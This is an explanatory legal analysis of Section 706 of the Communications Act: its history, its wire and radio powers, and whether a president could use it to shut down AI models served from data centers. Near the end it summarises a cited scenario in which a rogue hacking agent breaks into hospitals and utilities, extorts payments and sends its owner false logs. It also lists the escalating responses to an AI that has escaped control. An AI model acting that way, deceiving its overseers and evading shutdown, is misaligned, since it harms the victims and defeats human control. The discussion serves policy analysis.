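# Section 706 of the Communications Act and the Power to Shut Down AI Systems

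## What Section 706 says and how presidents have used it

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is a United States federal law that lets the president close communications facilities, or put them under government control, in wartime and in some other emergencies. Congress wrote it with radio stations, telephone exchanges and telegraph cables in mind. Critics now call it an "internet kill switch", meaning a legal power to order private companies to cut off all or part of the internet, since no single physical switch exists. Many AI services depend on the same networks because their models run in data centers and users reach them over the internet. No known order has applied the law to the internet or to AI, so any answer to whether a president could use it to switch off an AI service has to start from the law's wording and from what presidents did with it in the age of the telegraph.

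Section 706 was originally section 606 of the Act, and Congress renumbered it in 1984. Wartime documents therefore cite section 606, and the law is still section 606 in Title 47 of the U.S. Code. An unrelated Section 706, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, concerns the spread of broadband.

### The powers and their limits

Subsection (a) applies only while the United States is at war. The president may then direct communications carriers, such as telephone companies, to give priority to messages that he judges essential to national defense, and a carrier that obeys is immune from liability for doing so. This power lets him prioritize traffic but not shut anything down. The communications scholar Matthew Conaty, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, argues that a president could still abuse it by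 degrading online platforms he considers hostile or slowing the data centers behind them. Even on that reading, the order would go to a carrier and affect the platform only indirectly.

Subsection (b) makes it a crime to obstruct communications by force or threats during wartime, and it allows the president to use the armed forces to keep them open.

Subsections (c) and (d) contain the powers to close and to take over. Subsection (c) covers radio ("the radio power") and subsection (d) covers wire ("the wire power"). Both also let the president suspend or amend the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry.

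| | Radio power, subsection (c) | Wire power, subsection (d) |
|---|---|---|
| What the president must proclaim | War, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency; he may also act to preserve US neutrality | A state or threat of war involving the United States |
| What he may close | Any radio station, and any transmitting device that could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles | Any facility or station for wire communication |
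| What he may let a government department use or control | The same stations and devices | The same facilities and stations |
| How long the power lasts | No fixed limit | At most until six months after the war or threat ends |
| How Congress may end it early | No special procedure | A concurrent resolution, meaning a vote of both houses that does not go to the president |

The most important difference is what the president must proclaim. If he proclaims a national emergency over, say, an epidemic or a financial panic, he can close radio transmitters, but Section 706 gives him no authority over a cable or a telephone exchange until he proclaims a state or threat of war. However, "threat of war" can be read broadly, and the president himself makes the proclamation.

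The two powers also have different time limits. Under subsection (g), no action the president takes under the wire power can stay in effect after that power expires, so a closure order must end no later than six months after the war or threat does. The radio power has no such clause. When it rests on a national emergency, the National Emergencies Act ends that emergency after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents routinely do so, according to *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018) by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University.

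In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot change legal rights by a vote that bypasses the president's signature or veto. That reasoning makes it doubtful that a court would now honor a concurrent resolution ending the wire power. Congress could still end the power by passing an ordinary law, but the president could veto it.

Subsection (e) requires the government to compensate owners whose facilities it uses or controls. The president determines the just amount and certifies it to Congress for payment. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 percent of it and may sue the government for more. The subsection does not provide compensation for an owner whose facility the president only closes. That owner would have to seek payment on other grounds, most obviously the Constitution's ban on taking private property without just compensation.

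Subsection (g) also bars the president from rewriting FCC rules in ways that the FCC itself could not. Subsection (h) sets the penalties for willful disobedience. An individual faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to $5,000. Anyone who disobeys with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $20,000.

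### What counts as wire communication

The scope of subsection (d) depends on the meaning of "wire communication". The Act's definition, at 47 U.S.C. § 153, begins with the "transmission of writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds", so the kind of content hardly matters. A telegram is writing, a telephone call is sound, and a stream of digital pulses is at least a signal.

The transmission has to travel "by aid of wire, cable, or other like connection". A copper telephone line and an undersea telegraph cable plainly qualify. Optical fiber was not in commercial use in 1934, but people call it cable, and it does the same job. The connection has to run "between the points of origin and reception", meaning from the sender to the receiver.

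The definition also covers "all instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" that are "incidental to such transmission", including "the receipt, forwarding, and delivery of communications". Wire communication therefore includes the equipment and work that help a message on its way, such as a switchboard or a telegraph office that takes in messages and sends them out by messenger, as well as the wire itself. The word "incidental" limits the definition to equipment and services that serve the transmission. It is disputed whether the definition covers the internet at all, and whether it reaches a computer at the end of the line that does something other than pass messages along.

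### The First World War

Presidential control of radio is older than the Communications Act. According to Conaty, station licenses under the Radio Act of 1912 allowed the president to close or seize a station "in time of war or public peril or disaster". Woodrow Wilson used this power within weeks of the country's entry into the First World War. The hobbyist site RF Cafe gives the title of his order of 30 April 1917 as "Taking Over Necessary and Closing Unnecessary Radio Stations". The radio power in Section 706 still allows the president to take over or close stations.

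No standing law of this kind covered wire communications. In April 1917 Wilson ordered the censorship of cable, telegraph and telephone lines, citing only the Constitution and the declaration of war. In July 1918 Congress passed a joint resolution letting him take over the systems for the rest of the war. *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), from the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, reprints the resolution and the two proclamations that followed. Postmaster General Albert Burleson took control of every telegraph and telephone system in the country at midnight on 31 July 1918, and of the American-owned marine cables on 2 November, nine days before the armistice.

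Service continued after the government took control. Wilson told the companies' managers and employees to keep operating as usual under the companies' own names, and he let the companies pay their regular dividends. When the takeover reached the Supreme Court in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the justices held, according to Conaty, that courts had no power to decide a claim that the president had merely abused his discretion.

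All of this happened before Section 706 existed. The 1918 resolution lapsed with the peace, but Congress later reused two parts of it in Section 706: the compensation formula, under which the government pays 75 percent up front and the owner can sue for the rest, and the clause in subsection (f) that preserves state taxes and police regulations.

### How Congress added wire

The 1934 Act gave the president emergency power over radio but not wire. In June 1941, as another war approached, an official asked what the president could do about messages leaving the country. Charles Fahy, the assistant solicitor general, answered in the Justice Department's *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* (1941). He said the Act covered radio, but he found no comparable emergency power over cables in the Act or any other statute. He believed the president's constitutional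 authority as commander in chief still allowed him to control cable messages during an unlimited national emergency, but he recommended legislation to remove any doubt.

The House committee reported its bill on 18 December 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It argued mainly that the Army or Navy might need to use or close a line at once, and that negotiating a contract with the owner would take too long. The large number of owners made the problem worse. They included several thousand independent telephone companies, the telegraph and cable firms, and businesses outside the communications industry that owned thousands of miles of wire for their own use. The committee also argued that control of radio would be of little use without control of wire, since many routes combined the two and a sender shut out of one could often switch to the other.

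The committee wanted the president to be able to reach private lines whose owners were not common carriers (companies that carry messages for the general public). An AI company therefore could not escape the wire power merely by arguing that it is not a telephone company. It would need to argue that its machines are not facilities for wire communication.

The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce described the power as narrow. It said it was not endorsing government ownership or control as a general policy, and that no agency planned to take over communication systems in general. It said the president would use the power "in particular instances", when wartime needs demanded it. These assurances are evidence of what Congress expected, but they did not become part of the text, which allows the closing of "any facility or station".

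The limits in the text were deliberate. The committee described the wire power as in substance the same as the radio power "in time of war or threatened war", and left out the peacetime emergencies that also allow the use of the radio power. In the bill as first introduced, the six-month cutoff applied grammatically only to the suspension of FCC rules, so closures and takeovers would have had no time limit. The committee moved the cutoff to the front of the sentence so that it applied to all three. Congress then added the clause in subsection (g) against actions that outlast the power, and the amendment became law on 26 January 1942.

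### The Second World War

Franklin Roosevelt delegated both powers to the Defense Communications Board, which consisted of the FCC chairman, the communications chiefs of the Army and Navy, and senior officials from the State and Treasury departments. On 10 December 1941, Executive Order 8964, *Prescribing Regulations Governing the Use, Control and Closing of Radio Stations* (1941), gave the Board the radio power and the power over priority messages. *Executive Order 9089* (Roosevelt, 1942) added the wire power on 6 March 1942, and *Executive Order 9183* (Roosevelt, 1942) renamed the body the Board of War Communications that June.

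The two orders are worded almost identically and are stricter than the statute. The Board could name particular facilities, or whole classes of them, for a department to use, inspect or close, but only where the step was essential to national defense and the successful conduct of the war. It was to avoid disrupting industry or civilian morale as far as possible. Owners went on running their businesses unless the Board decided otherwise. A later president could drop all these restraints, since Roosevelt imposed them by executive order and the statute does not require them.

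Neither order closed anything by itself, but there is good evidence that restrictions on radio followed. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1942), a trade newsletter, printed a Board order that placed every coastal and marine relay station in the country at the Navy's disposal, for use, control or closure as the secretary of the navy saw fit. Amateur operators went off the air. Bulletins from December 1941, preserved in *Messages copied from W1AW about WWII*, told them that they could transmit again only on FCC orders, after a public official had certified to the Board that defense required it. According to RF Cafe, the general amateur shutdown lasted until November 1945.

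Use of the wire power is less well documented than use of the radio power. The National Archives' *Records of the Board of War Communications* says the Board controlled the use of radio and wire and "directed the closing of stations and facilities", but it does not separate the two. The Brennan Center for Justice reports that the Board exercised its authority throughout the war, but in an entry on the radio power. The Board certainly had the wire power and probably used it in some form. It is harder to find a documented case of the Board closing a particular wire facility, and nothing in the record resembles the nationwide takeover of 1918.

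Harry Truman abolished the Board in February 1947 and revoked the orders behind it. In July, Congress set 25 July 1947 as the end of the war for the purposes of this section, so the wartime power over wire communications could not last past January 1948.

### Amendment and delegation since 1947

Congress last changed the substance of the law in October 1951, during the Korean War. It worried that enemy aircraft or ships could steer by American radio signals, so it extended the radio power beyond stations to other transmitting devices that might serve as navigational aids. It also added the criminal penalties. The wording of the wire power has not changed since 1942.

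Since then, presidents have mostly issued instructions about who would exercise the powers if they were needed. Truman's Executive Order 10312, of December 1951, provided for emergency control of radio stations and gave the FCC a role in it. A 1970 order assigned the priority, radio and wire powers to the director of the Office of Telecommunications Policy, a White House office. After the September 2001 attacks, George W. Bush's Executive Order 13231 gave the radio power to a committee on emergency communications. As of 2019, the Brennan Center for Justice listed that as the most recent delegation. None of these orders closed a station or seized a line.

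Barack Obama was more cautious. His *Executive Order 13618* (2012) directed two White House officials to advise the president on how to use Section 706 and to monitor any use of it, but gave them no power to act themselves. The order also dissolved the National Communications System. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security and Emergency Preparedness Communications* (2012) explains that John F. Kennedy set up this body after the Cuban missile crisis to coordinate the government's emergency communications.

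Eight years later, Trump (2020) returned to delegation in *Executive Order 13961*, which assigned the priority, radio and wire powers and the duty to settle compensation to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science adviser. The delegation takes effect only after the president issues any proclamations and findings that Section 706 requires. Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14146* (2025), issued on his last full day in office, revoked most of that order but kept the delegation.

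Two months later Trump, back in office, ordered a review of national continuity policies, the plans for keeping the government running in a crisis. The law firm Wiley's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* (2025) identifies the directive as Executive Order 14239. The White House text lists the 2012 and 2020 orders among those that officials should consider revising or replacing within 180 days. The copy of the U.S. Code that the Government Publishing Office certified in March 2026 still includes the delegation to the science adviser.

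## Whether the wire power reaches AI run in data centers

No court has decided whether the wire power covers the internet, let alone an AI model that people use over it. An argument that it covers such a model needs three premises:

1. Internet traffic is wire communication.
2. A data center that serves a model to users is a facility for wire communication, or does work incidental to such communication.
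3. The power to close a facility includes the power to stop one service running in it.

The wire power also requires the president to have proclaimed a state or threat of war. Officials and scholars have mostly argued about internet traffic, because they had cyberattacks and shutdowns in mind. They have written very little about data centers, where the argument that the power applies is weakest.

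### Internet traffic as wire communication

An internet message consists of signals that travel by cable from a sender to a receiver, which is close to the Act's definition of communication by wire. Radio often carries the message for part of the route. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Architecture* (2026) describes a laptop message that goes by Wi-Fi to a router and then by optical fiber to a server. But routes that combined wire and radio were already common when Congress added the wire power. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), Comcast conceded that its internet service was communication by wire for the purposes of the FCC's basic jurisdiction.

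Congress came closest to debating the point in 2010. Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper had introduced *S. 3480* (U.S. Senate, 2010), a cybersecurity bill that would have let the president order emergency measures at critical infrastructure. Philip Reitinger, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, preferred to adjust existing law. He said in written testimony that Section 706 and other laws "already address Presidential emergency authorities" (quoted in Rosenzweig, 2012, *The Internet "Kill Switch" Debate*).

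Reitinger was less sure under questioning, according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Security--2010* (2011). Collins asked whether any legal research, FCC opinion or court decision made clear that Section 706 could apply to an attack short of war or the threat of war. Reitinger named none and said many legal questions were still unanswered. Lieberman called the old law "at best unclear".

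Eight days later the sponsors sounded much more confident. Their fact sheet, the committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), said Section 706 gave the president "nearly unchecked authority" to close wire facilities. The next day, Lieberman said in the committee's *S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act* that the president could "arguably" shut down much of the nation's communications. In December, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010, Senate Report 111-368) said the committee understood the law to let the president "shut a network down".

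The sponsors had a reason to read the old law broadly, because critics were calling their bill a kill switch. They replied that the president already had a "sledgehammer" and that they were offering a "scalpel". The trade group CCIA objected that the bill would leave the president's existing power in place. The bill never passed, and a committee's opinion in 2010 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1942.

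David Opderbeck, a law professor at Seton Hall, disputed the committee's reading in *Cybersecurity and Executive Power*, calling it a "dramatic and unprecedented assertion of authority over Internet governance". His textual argument concerns the radio power, which refers to devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Read literally, that covers anything that runs on electricity, but Opderbeck takes it to mean broadcast equipment that the government already regulates, because the same sentence provides for suspending the rules that apply to those devices. His argument is harder to apply to the wire power, whose closing clause has no such reference to rules.

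A year later, Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* raised a different worry. The FCC was claiming jurisdiction over the internet to enforce net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not interfere with the services and content on their networks. Opderbeck argued that if the internet fell under the Communications Act for that purpose, the president's emergency powers might apply to it too. Many opponents of a kill switch were therefore supporting the legal theory most likely to give the president that power.

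Laura West, an Army lawyer at US Cyber Command, replied in *Building Cyber Walls* (2021) that the president has no such power and that Congress should create a better one. She points out that Congress wrote the Act decades before the internet existed and has since favored regulating the internet lightly. She mostly discusses the radio power, because she thinks few cyberattacks would amount to a state or threat of war. She addresses the wire power in a footnote, saying the internet fits better under "electronic communications", a category in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. This argument is weak because that law, passed in 1986, defines "wire communication" for its own purposes as the transmission of the human voice. The Communications Act's 1934 definition includes writing and signals of all kinds.

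Conaty finds the law more open-ended than either of them does. He told GBH that it could cover some digital media because the FCC's net neutrality rules had reclassified internet providers as common carriers. In his piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, he also notes that FCC regulations define a "wartime emergency" as an event that permits the president to use his Section 706 powers, which is circular.

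The net neutrality route has since narrowed. In 2024 the FCC again classified broadband access as a "telecommunications service", whose providers are common carriers. *Brief Amicus Curiae of Former FCC Chief Technologist Scott Jordan* (Jordan, 2024) urged the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit to uphold the order, but the court set it aside in January 2025. The court held that broadband providers offer an "information service", which the FCC cannot regulate as common carriage. West had expected courts to reach this result by deferring to the FCC, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, and the Sixth Circuit relied on its own reading of the Act.

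The ruling makes it harder to use subsection (a), on priority messages, against broadband providers, because that subsection applies only to carriers. It does not settle the reach of the wire power in subsection (d), which refers to "wire communication" and mentions neither carriers nor the two service categories Congress added to the Act in 1996. An information service also works, by definition, "via telecommunications", so it involves transmission however the FCC classifies the service. The wire power therefore probably covers the cables and routers that carry internet traffic.

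### The data center as a facility

When someone sends a question to a cloud-hosted model, the network carries the text to a data center. Routers and gateway servers there pass it to the machines that run the model, which compute an answer, and the network carries the answer back. The routers and gateways do roughly what a telegraph office did, but it is harder to say whether the wire power covers the machines that compute the answer.

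A president's lawyers would say that the computing is incidental to the transmission, because without the model's servers there would be nothing to transmit. They would add that the definition includes the "receipt" of communications, and that the servers receive the question and originate the answer.

In an AI data center, transmission serves the computing, rather than the reverse. A newspaper in 1942 depended on stories received by telegraph, yet it would have been odd to call its printing presses facilities for wire communication. A data center that stores and forwards email comes closer to being such a facility because it relays people's messages, whereas a model produces new ones.

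The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit made a similar distinction in *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005). The FCC had relied on the same statutory language about receipt and incidental apparatus to order manufacturers to build copy protection into digital television receivers. The court held that this language did not extend to what a receiver does once the transmission is complete. The case concerned the FCC's jurisdiction, not the president's war powers, but the definition is the same. The FCC itself had long distinguished basic transmission from "enhanced services" that process a customer's information. It did so in the proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries, which West describes, and declined to regulate those services.

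The president could close a wire facility under subsection (d) even if no FCC rule governs it. Another objection rests on the clause that lets the president suspend rules "prescribed by the Commission" for wire facilities. West argues, about the parallel clause in the radio power, that the FCC has no internet rules to suspend and that the power is therefore empty. But the heading in the U.S. Code (2002) lists suspending rules, closing facilities and government use as separate items, and the text numbers them separately. This reading also fits the 1941 House committee's wish to reach private lines.

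The wire power thus plausibly reaches an AI company's private fiber between two of its sites and the networking equipment inside its buildings. The processors that run the model are probably not wire facilities on an ordinary reading, though no court has said so.

### Stopping one service

Subsection (d) lets the president close "any facility or station" and have its equipment removed, but it does not mention stopping only part of what a facility does. Most data centers do many things at once, and a president worried about one AI model might not want to shut down a hospital's records system in the same building.

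The natural reply is that a president who may close a telephone exchange may also order it to stop serving one line, because the greater power includes the lesser. Roosevelt's wartime orders give this some support, since they let the Defense Communications Board supervise facilities as well as close them.

However, Senate Report 111-368 said, in a passage that Opderbeck quotes, that it was "not clear" that the president could order "a lesser action", such as blocking one malicious signature (a pattern that identifies an attack). It expressed the same doubt about whether he could direct a company outside the communications sector, such as an electricity generator, to protect its own networks. Both doubts are relevant to AI, because an order to switch off one model is a lesser action and an AI developer is arguably outside the communications sector.

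The wording of the 1918 resolution, which Opderbeck also quotes, may strengthen the doubt. The resolution let the president take over any telegraph or telephone system "or any part thereof", words that Congress did not put in Section 706. This suggests that Congress knew how to grant power over parts of a system when it wanted to. The omission is limited evidence, though, because a "facility" is already smaller than a "system".

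The government could avoid the problem by taking control of the facility instead of closing it. A department that controls a facility can presumably decide which services it runs. But the government would then owe the owner compensation, and the facility would still have to qualify as one for wire communication.

### How clear the authority must be

In old cases on wartime communications, courts deferred heavily to the president. Conaty cites *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson*, in which a federal court in New York said the 1918 resolution put the companies' property at the president's general disposal, without inquiry into his specific purposes. In a later case, *Bendix Aviation Corp. v. FCC*, the court accepted the Korean War emergency as a reason for reassigning radio bands without the usual public comment.

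This deference has a limit. In *Dakota Central*, the Supreme Court declined to review an abuse of discretion but distinguished that from "a want of power". The existence of a threat of war looks like a matter of discretion, but a court could decide even in wartime whether a data center is a facility for wire communication, because that depends on what power Congress granted.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court gave a narrow answer to a comparable question. The president had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the emergency law presidents invoke most often, and the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The Brennan Center for Justice had argued in a brief that the Court should not read tariffs into IEEPA without clear evidence that Congress intended them.

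The majority split over the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly before the executive can claim a power of vast economic or political significance. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

In one respect, Section 706 is safer from this kind of challenge than the tariffs were. It expressly allows the president to close wire facilities, whereas IEEPA does not mention tariffs. An order to close a cable would fit that text, but an order to close a computing center would need a creative reading, and the tariff ruling would help the center's owner challenge it. The government would answer that the major questions doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, as Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent, and that a proclaimed threat of war is about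 as strong an example of foreign affairs as one could find.

If Section 706 does not authorize the President to shut down AI run in data centers, the Constitution is unlikely to do so. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it.

### Six possible orders

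The verdicts below are inferences from the text and the precedents, and they assume a valid proclamation of a state or threat of war.

The president's legal position is strongest for ordering carriers to block a model's traffic. The carrier's cables and routers are very likely wire facilities, so he could close the link that serves a data center, or have a department take control of the carrier's equipment and filter the traffic. His power to order filtering without a closure or takeover is less certain, because the Senate committee doubted that the law authorizes lesser actions of this kind. Blocking might also work badly. The Congressional Research Service, discussing foreign access to American AI services, warns that disconnecting a country's main internet links would cut off everyone there, not only the intended targets.

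The president might not need to issue the order. The telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce, in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), imagines a president who warns mobile carriers to drop certain content or risk having their networks shut down. A carrier might drop an AI service in response to the same threat, and then no court would rule on whether the law allowed it.

**Closing a developer's public access point.** Outside users usually reach a model through a website or a programming interface, and gateway servers receive their requests. If those servers are separate machines that mainly pass messages along, the president has a reasonable case for closing them. But the gateway is often software running on a cloud company's shared computers, and it is a stretch to call a program a "facility" under Section 706. The developer could also open another gateway elsewhere unless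 the order covered that too, and the model would still run for the developer's own staff.

The wire power probably would not let the president close a whole data center built to run AI models. The government would argue that the building qualifies because it is full of cables and switches, but hospitals and banks are too, and on that reading the power would reach almost every large building in the country. A court would more likely ask what the building is for, and a site where carriers connect their networks to one another would qualify. This limit matters less because the president could still cut the data center's outside links, which would leave remote users unable to reach it.

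**Taking over a data center.** The government may take control only of the kinds of facility it may close, so it is again doubtful whether a data center qualifies. If it does, Section 706's phrase "apparatus and equipment" describes its processors and cooling systems well enough. The phrase does not naturally describe a model's parameters, which are data and may belong to the developer even when another company owns the building. The president could probably take over the network equipment, but he has a weak claim to the computing hall and a weaker one to the model.

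**Halting a training run with no outside users.** The power is better read as not covering a training run inside one site. Thousands of processors in the run exchange signals by cable, so a very literal reader could call the run itself wire communication, but that reading would also make every desktop computer a wire facility, since its parts signal to each other over wires. A run spread over several sites is more exposed because the fiber between them is an ordinary long-distance line, and closing it could stop the run or slow it badly.

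Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model to a private computer, it can answer questions without a connection. A computer running the model offline is not assisting any transmission, so the president cannot close it under Section 706. He might try to shut down the servers that distribute the model, which would raise the same issues as closing a developer's access point, but existing copies would keep working.

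### Whether the radio power fills the gaps

The President can invoke the radio power in a national emergency, but cannot use it to close a server in a data center. Rosenzweig reports an argument by some lawyers that Section 706 applies to cyber emergencies because computers emit electromagnetic radiation, and he thinks both sides have a plausible case. Under the text, however, the President can close a device that emits radiation only if it also passes the five-mile navigation test, and a server in a data center does not.

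Congress added that test to exclude ordinary equipment. West recounts the 1951 hearings, where an Air Force general, Francis Ankenbrandt, assured senators that televisions and taxi radios were outside the bill's purpose. An industry witness, David Smith, still feared that the wording could cover electric razors and oil heaters, and his association proposed the five-mile limit.

The president can suspend or amend FCC rules for a wider class of devices, with no five-mile limit. The FCC limits the radio interference that computers may cause, but suspending that rule would only let them cause more.

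The radio power can cut off some of a model's users. Cell towers are radio stations, so the navigation test does not apply to them. Joyce reads the law as allowing a president to shut down every licensed mobile network in the country. People with a wired connection could still use the model, and the data center, which depends on fiber, would keep running.

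## The warnings of Elizabeth Goitein and the Brennan Center

Elizabeth Goitein, senior director of the Liberty and National Security Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, thinks it is arguable but not settled that the wire power covers the internet. She worries about what a president could do by acting on that reading before anyone stopped him. The Center calls itself nonpartisan, while an NPR interview with Goitein, Michigan Public's *What Trump can do with emergency powers* (2025), calls it progressive.

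### The guide to emergency powers

Goitein oversaw the two years of research behind the Center's guide to emergency powers. Goitein (2024) told a Senate committee in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* that the researchers catalogued every statutory power that becomes available when a president declares a national emergency, then worked out when presidents had used each one. To find these uses, they searched the legal database Westlaw for documents citing each law. If an entry has no recorded use, the researchers found no citation, but a president may still have used the power.

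The guide sorts the powers by subject and by what is required before the president can use them. The table compares the count in the Brennan Center for Justice's 2019 edition with the later count, which combines the figures in Goitein's testimony with the 13 powers that only Congress can make available.

| What the power requires | 2019 edition | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Only the president's signature on a declaration | 96 | 99 |
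| A minor condition, such as an agency head's certificate | 12 | 13 |
| A more substantial condition | 15 | 25 |
| A declaration of emergency by Congress | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 136 | 150 |

Most of the growth is in powers that can be used only when a substantive condition is met. Abramsky (2026) reports in *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy* that in September 2026 Goitein still put the number of powers available to the president at 137.

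The guide covers only powers that become available in a national emergency. The radio power has its own entry. The wire power requires a proclaimed state or threat of war, so the guide mentions it only in its summary, in a list of laws that the Center finds particularly alarming, and does not count it among the 96 powers that need only the president's signature. In her testimony, Goitein distinguished the two triggers, but on NPR she combined them, saying that the president could take over radio or wire facilities after declaring "a national emergency or a threat of war". The distinction matters for cloud-hosted AI because it depends on fiber, which falls under the wire power.

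### The 2019 argument about the internet

In *The Alarming Scope of the President's Emergency Powers*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, Goitein (2019) writes that the wire power covered telephone calls and telegrams in 1942, so using it then probably caused inconvenience rather than havoc. She concedes that extending the law to the internet "might seem far-fetched", but notes that government officials had endorsed this reading in debates over cybersecurity bills. If they were right, a president could shut down or take control of internet traffic as soon as he proclaimed a threat of war.

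Goitein worries more about control than about a blackout. She argues that a government running the network could block particular websites, stop or monitor emails, and push favorable stories to the top of search results. She accepts that the American internet is too decentralized for the government to control it as China's and Russia's governments control theirs, and that lawsuits would follow at once. But she says a president who wanted to hamper his opponents before an election would not need complete control.

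The essay then describes how this might happen in late 2019, with President Trump facing impeachment and poor polls. He tweets that Iran is planning a cyber operation against the 2020 election, and his national security adviser claims to have seen classified proof. Iran responds angrily, and Trump threatens preemptive strikes. He then proclaims a threat of war and uses Section 706 to take over internet traffic, supposedly to keep out Iranian propaganda. He also invokes IEEPA to freeze the assets of Iran's alleged supporters. Using both laws, the government shuts down several left-leaning websites and civil-society groups, including some that work on voter turnout. Lower courts split, the Supreme Court sides with Trump 5–4, and he wins the election with very low turnout.

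None of this happened, and the story does not show that Section 706 would be enough by itself, because the story also relies on IEEPA. The essay is about speech and elections and does not mention AI models. Its most relevant claim is that the government could control computer systems connected to the internet, such as state voter databases. That claim stretches the statute, because a voter database is an endpoint of the network, like the processors that run a model. Goitein has a stronger argument that a president who controlled the network could cut off a website.

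Several people with government experience share her worry. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, lists the internet among the things a president could shut down, in Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*. Jessica Rosenworcel, who has also chaired the FCC, says more cautiously in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* that nobody has directly applied Section 706 to the internet, and that the law does not require the president to give Congress advance notice. At the end of November 2026, David Frum, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush, said that Trump "could take over the internet", according to Raw Story's *Trump sitting on emergency powers to 'take over the internet'* (2026). Frum spoke of emergency communications powers in general and did not name Section 706.

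This agreement adds only limited legal support. Rosenworcel relies on a 2010 Senate report, and the officials Goitein cites appear to have been speaking in the same debate, which produced assertions about the internet but no court ruling.

### What counts as a threat of war

Section 706 does not define a threat of war, and "threat" is a looser term than "war". Joyce argues in JURIST that the Act's references to war and national emergency are too vague to restrain even a president with a modest view of his powers. Presidents also sign findings their own staff do not believe. In 2015 Barack Obama declared Venezuela an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to impose sanctions under IEEPA. When Venezuela's president objected, Obama's deputy national security adviser said the United States did not really think Venezuela was a threat and that such orders were simply written that way.

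The president also doesn't have to wait for Congress to declare war. In March 2026, after Trump had begun a war with Iran without a vote in Congress, Waldman (2026) called the attack unconstitutional in *What Does War with Iran Have to Do with Elections?*, a Brennan Center newsletter. Even if a war is unconstitutional, the president who started it can truthfully proclaim that it exists. Seven years earlier, Goitein had imagined Trump manufacturing a confrontation with Iran. No Section 706 order against the internet is known to have followed the actual war.

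The phrase "threat of war" still has some meaning. Goitein makes a similar point about "emergency", which the National Emergencies Act does not define. Dictionaries agree that an emergency is unexpected and calls for immediate action, so a decades-old problem that has not worsened does not qualify. In its ordinary sense, a threat of war likewise requires some prospect of armed conflict with an enemy. Section 706 supports this reading because it leaves peacetime emergencies out of the power over wire communications, an omission that would have no effect if every grave danger counted as a threat of war.

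An AI-enabled cyberattack would most easily count as a "threat of war" if a foreign government were behind it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) warns that attackers could use Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws in software, to freeze payment networks, shut down hospitals and take internet services offline. If a hostile state did this on a large scale, a president could plausibly call it a threat of war, and it would hardly matter whether an AI or a human hacker had found the flaws. If a criminal gang did the same damage, it would be a crime and perhaps a national emergency. Evidence of who was responsible would therefore matter a great deal, and it might well be classified.

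An AI system acting outside human control is a harder case. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial hacking agent that runs on rented capacity in a data center. It breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, and sends its owner false logs. The incident looks like a disaster or a national emergency, which would allow the president to use the radio power but not the wire power, since nobody in the scenario is at war with the United States.

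A president's lawyers might answer that a hostile AI is itself an enemy, but that would stretch "war" well beyond what Congress had in mind in 1942. A stronger argument would be that the AI's attacks on another country could provoke that country to retaliate, since the threat of war would then come from a state. No court has considered either argument.

Even a valid proclamation might not stop the agent. Colgan and colleagues list six escalating responses to an AI that has escaped control. The fifth is forced disconnection from the network, just before cutting the electricity. They call the legal authorities for disconnection "ill-suited, untested, or both". Officials would also have to reach every private company that carries the data center's traffic, and one missed connection could leave the agent online.

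### Whether Congress could end it

Congress tried to limit emergency declarations with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president must publish his declaration and name the powers he intends to use, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Originally, Congress could also end an emergency by concurrent resolution, without his signature. After *INS v. Chadha*, Congress replaced that procedure with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Goitein told NPR that this left the president with his powers but removed the main check on them.

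The record since then supports her. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to fund a border wall, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, the attempts to override him won majorities of 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate, short of the required two-thirds. Congress has ended only one emergency under the Act, the one for COVID-19 in 2023, and Joe Biden signed that resolution after he had already promised to end the emergency himself.

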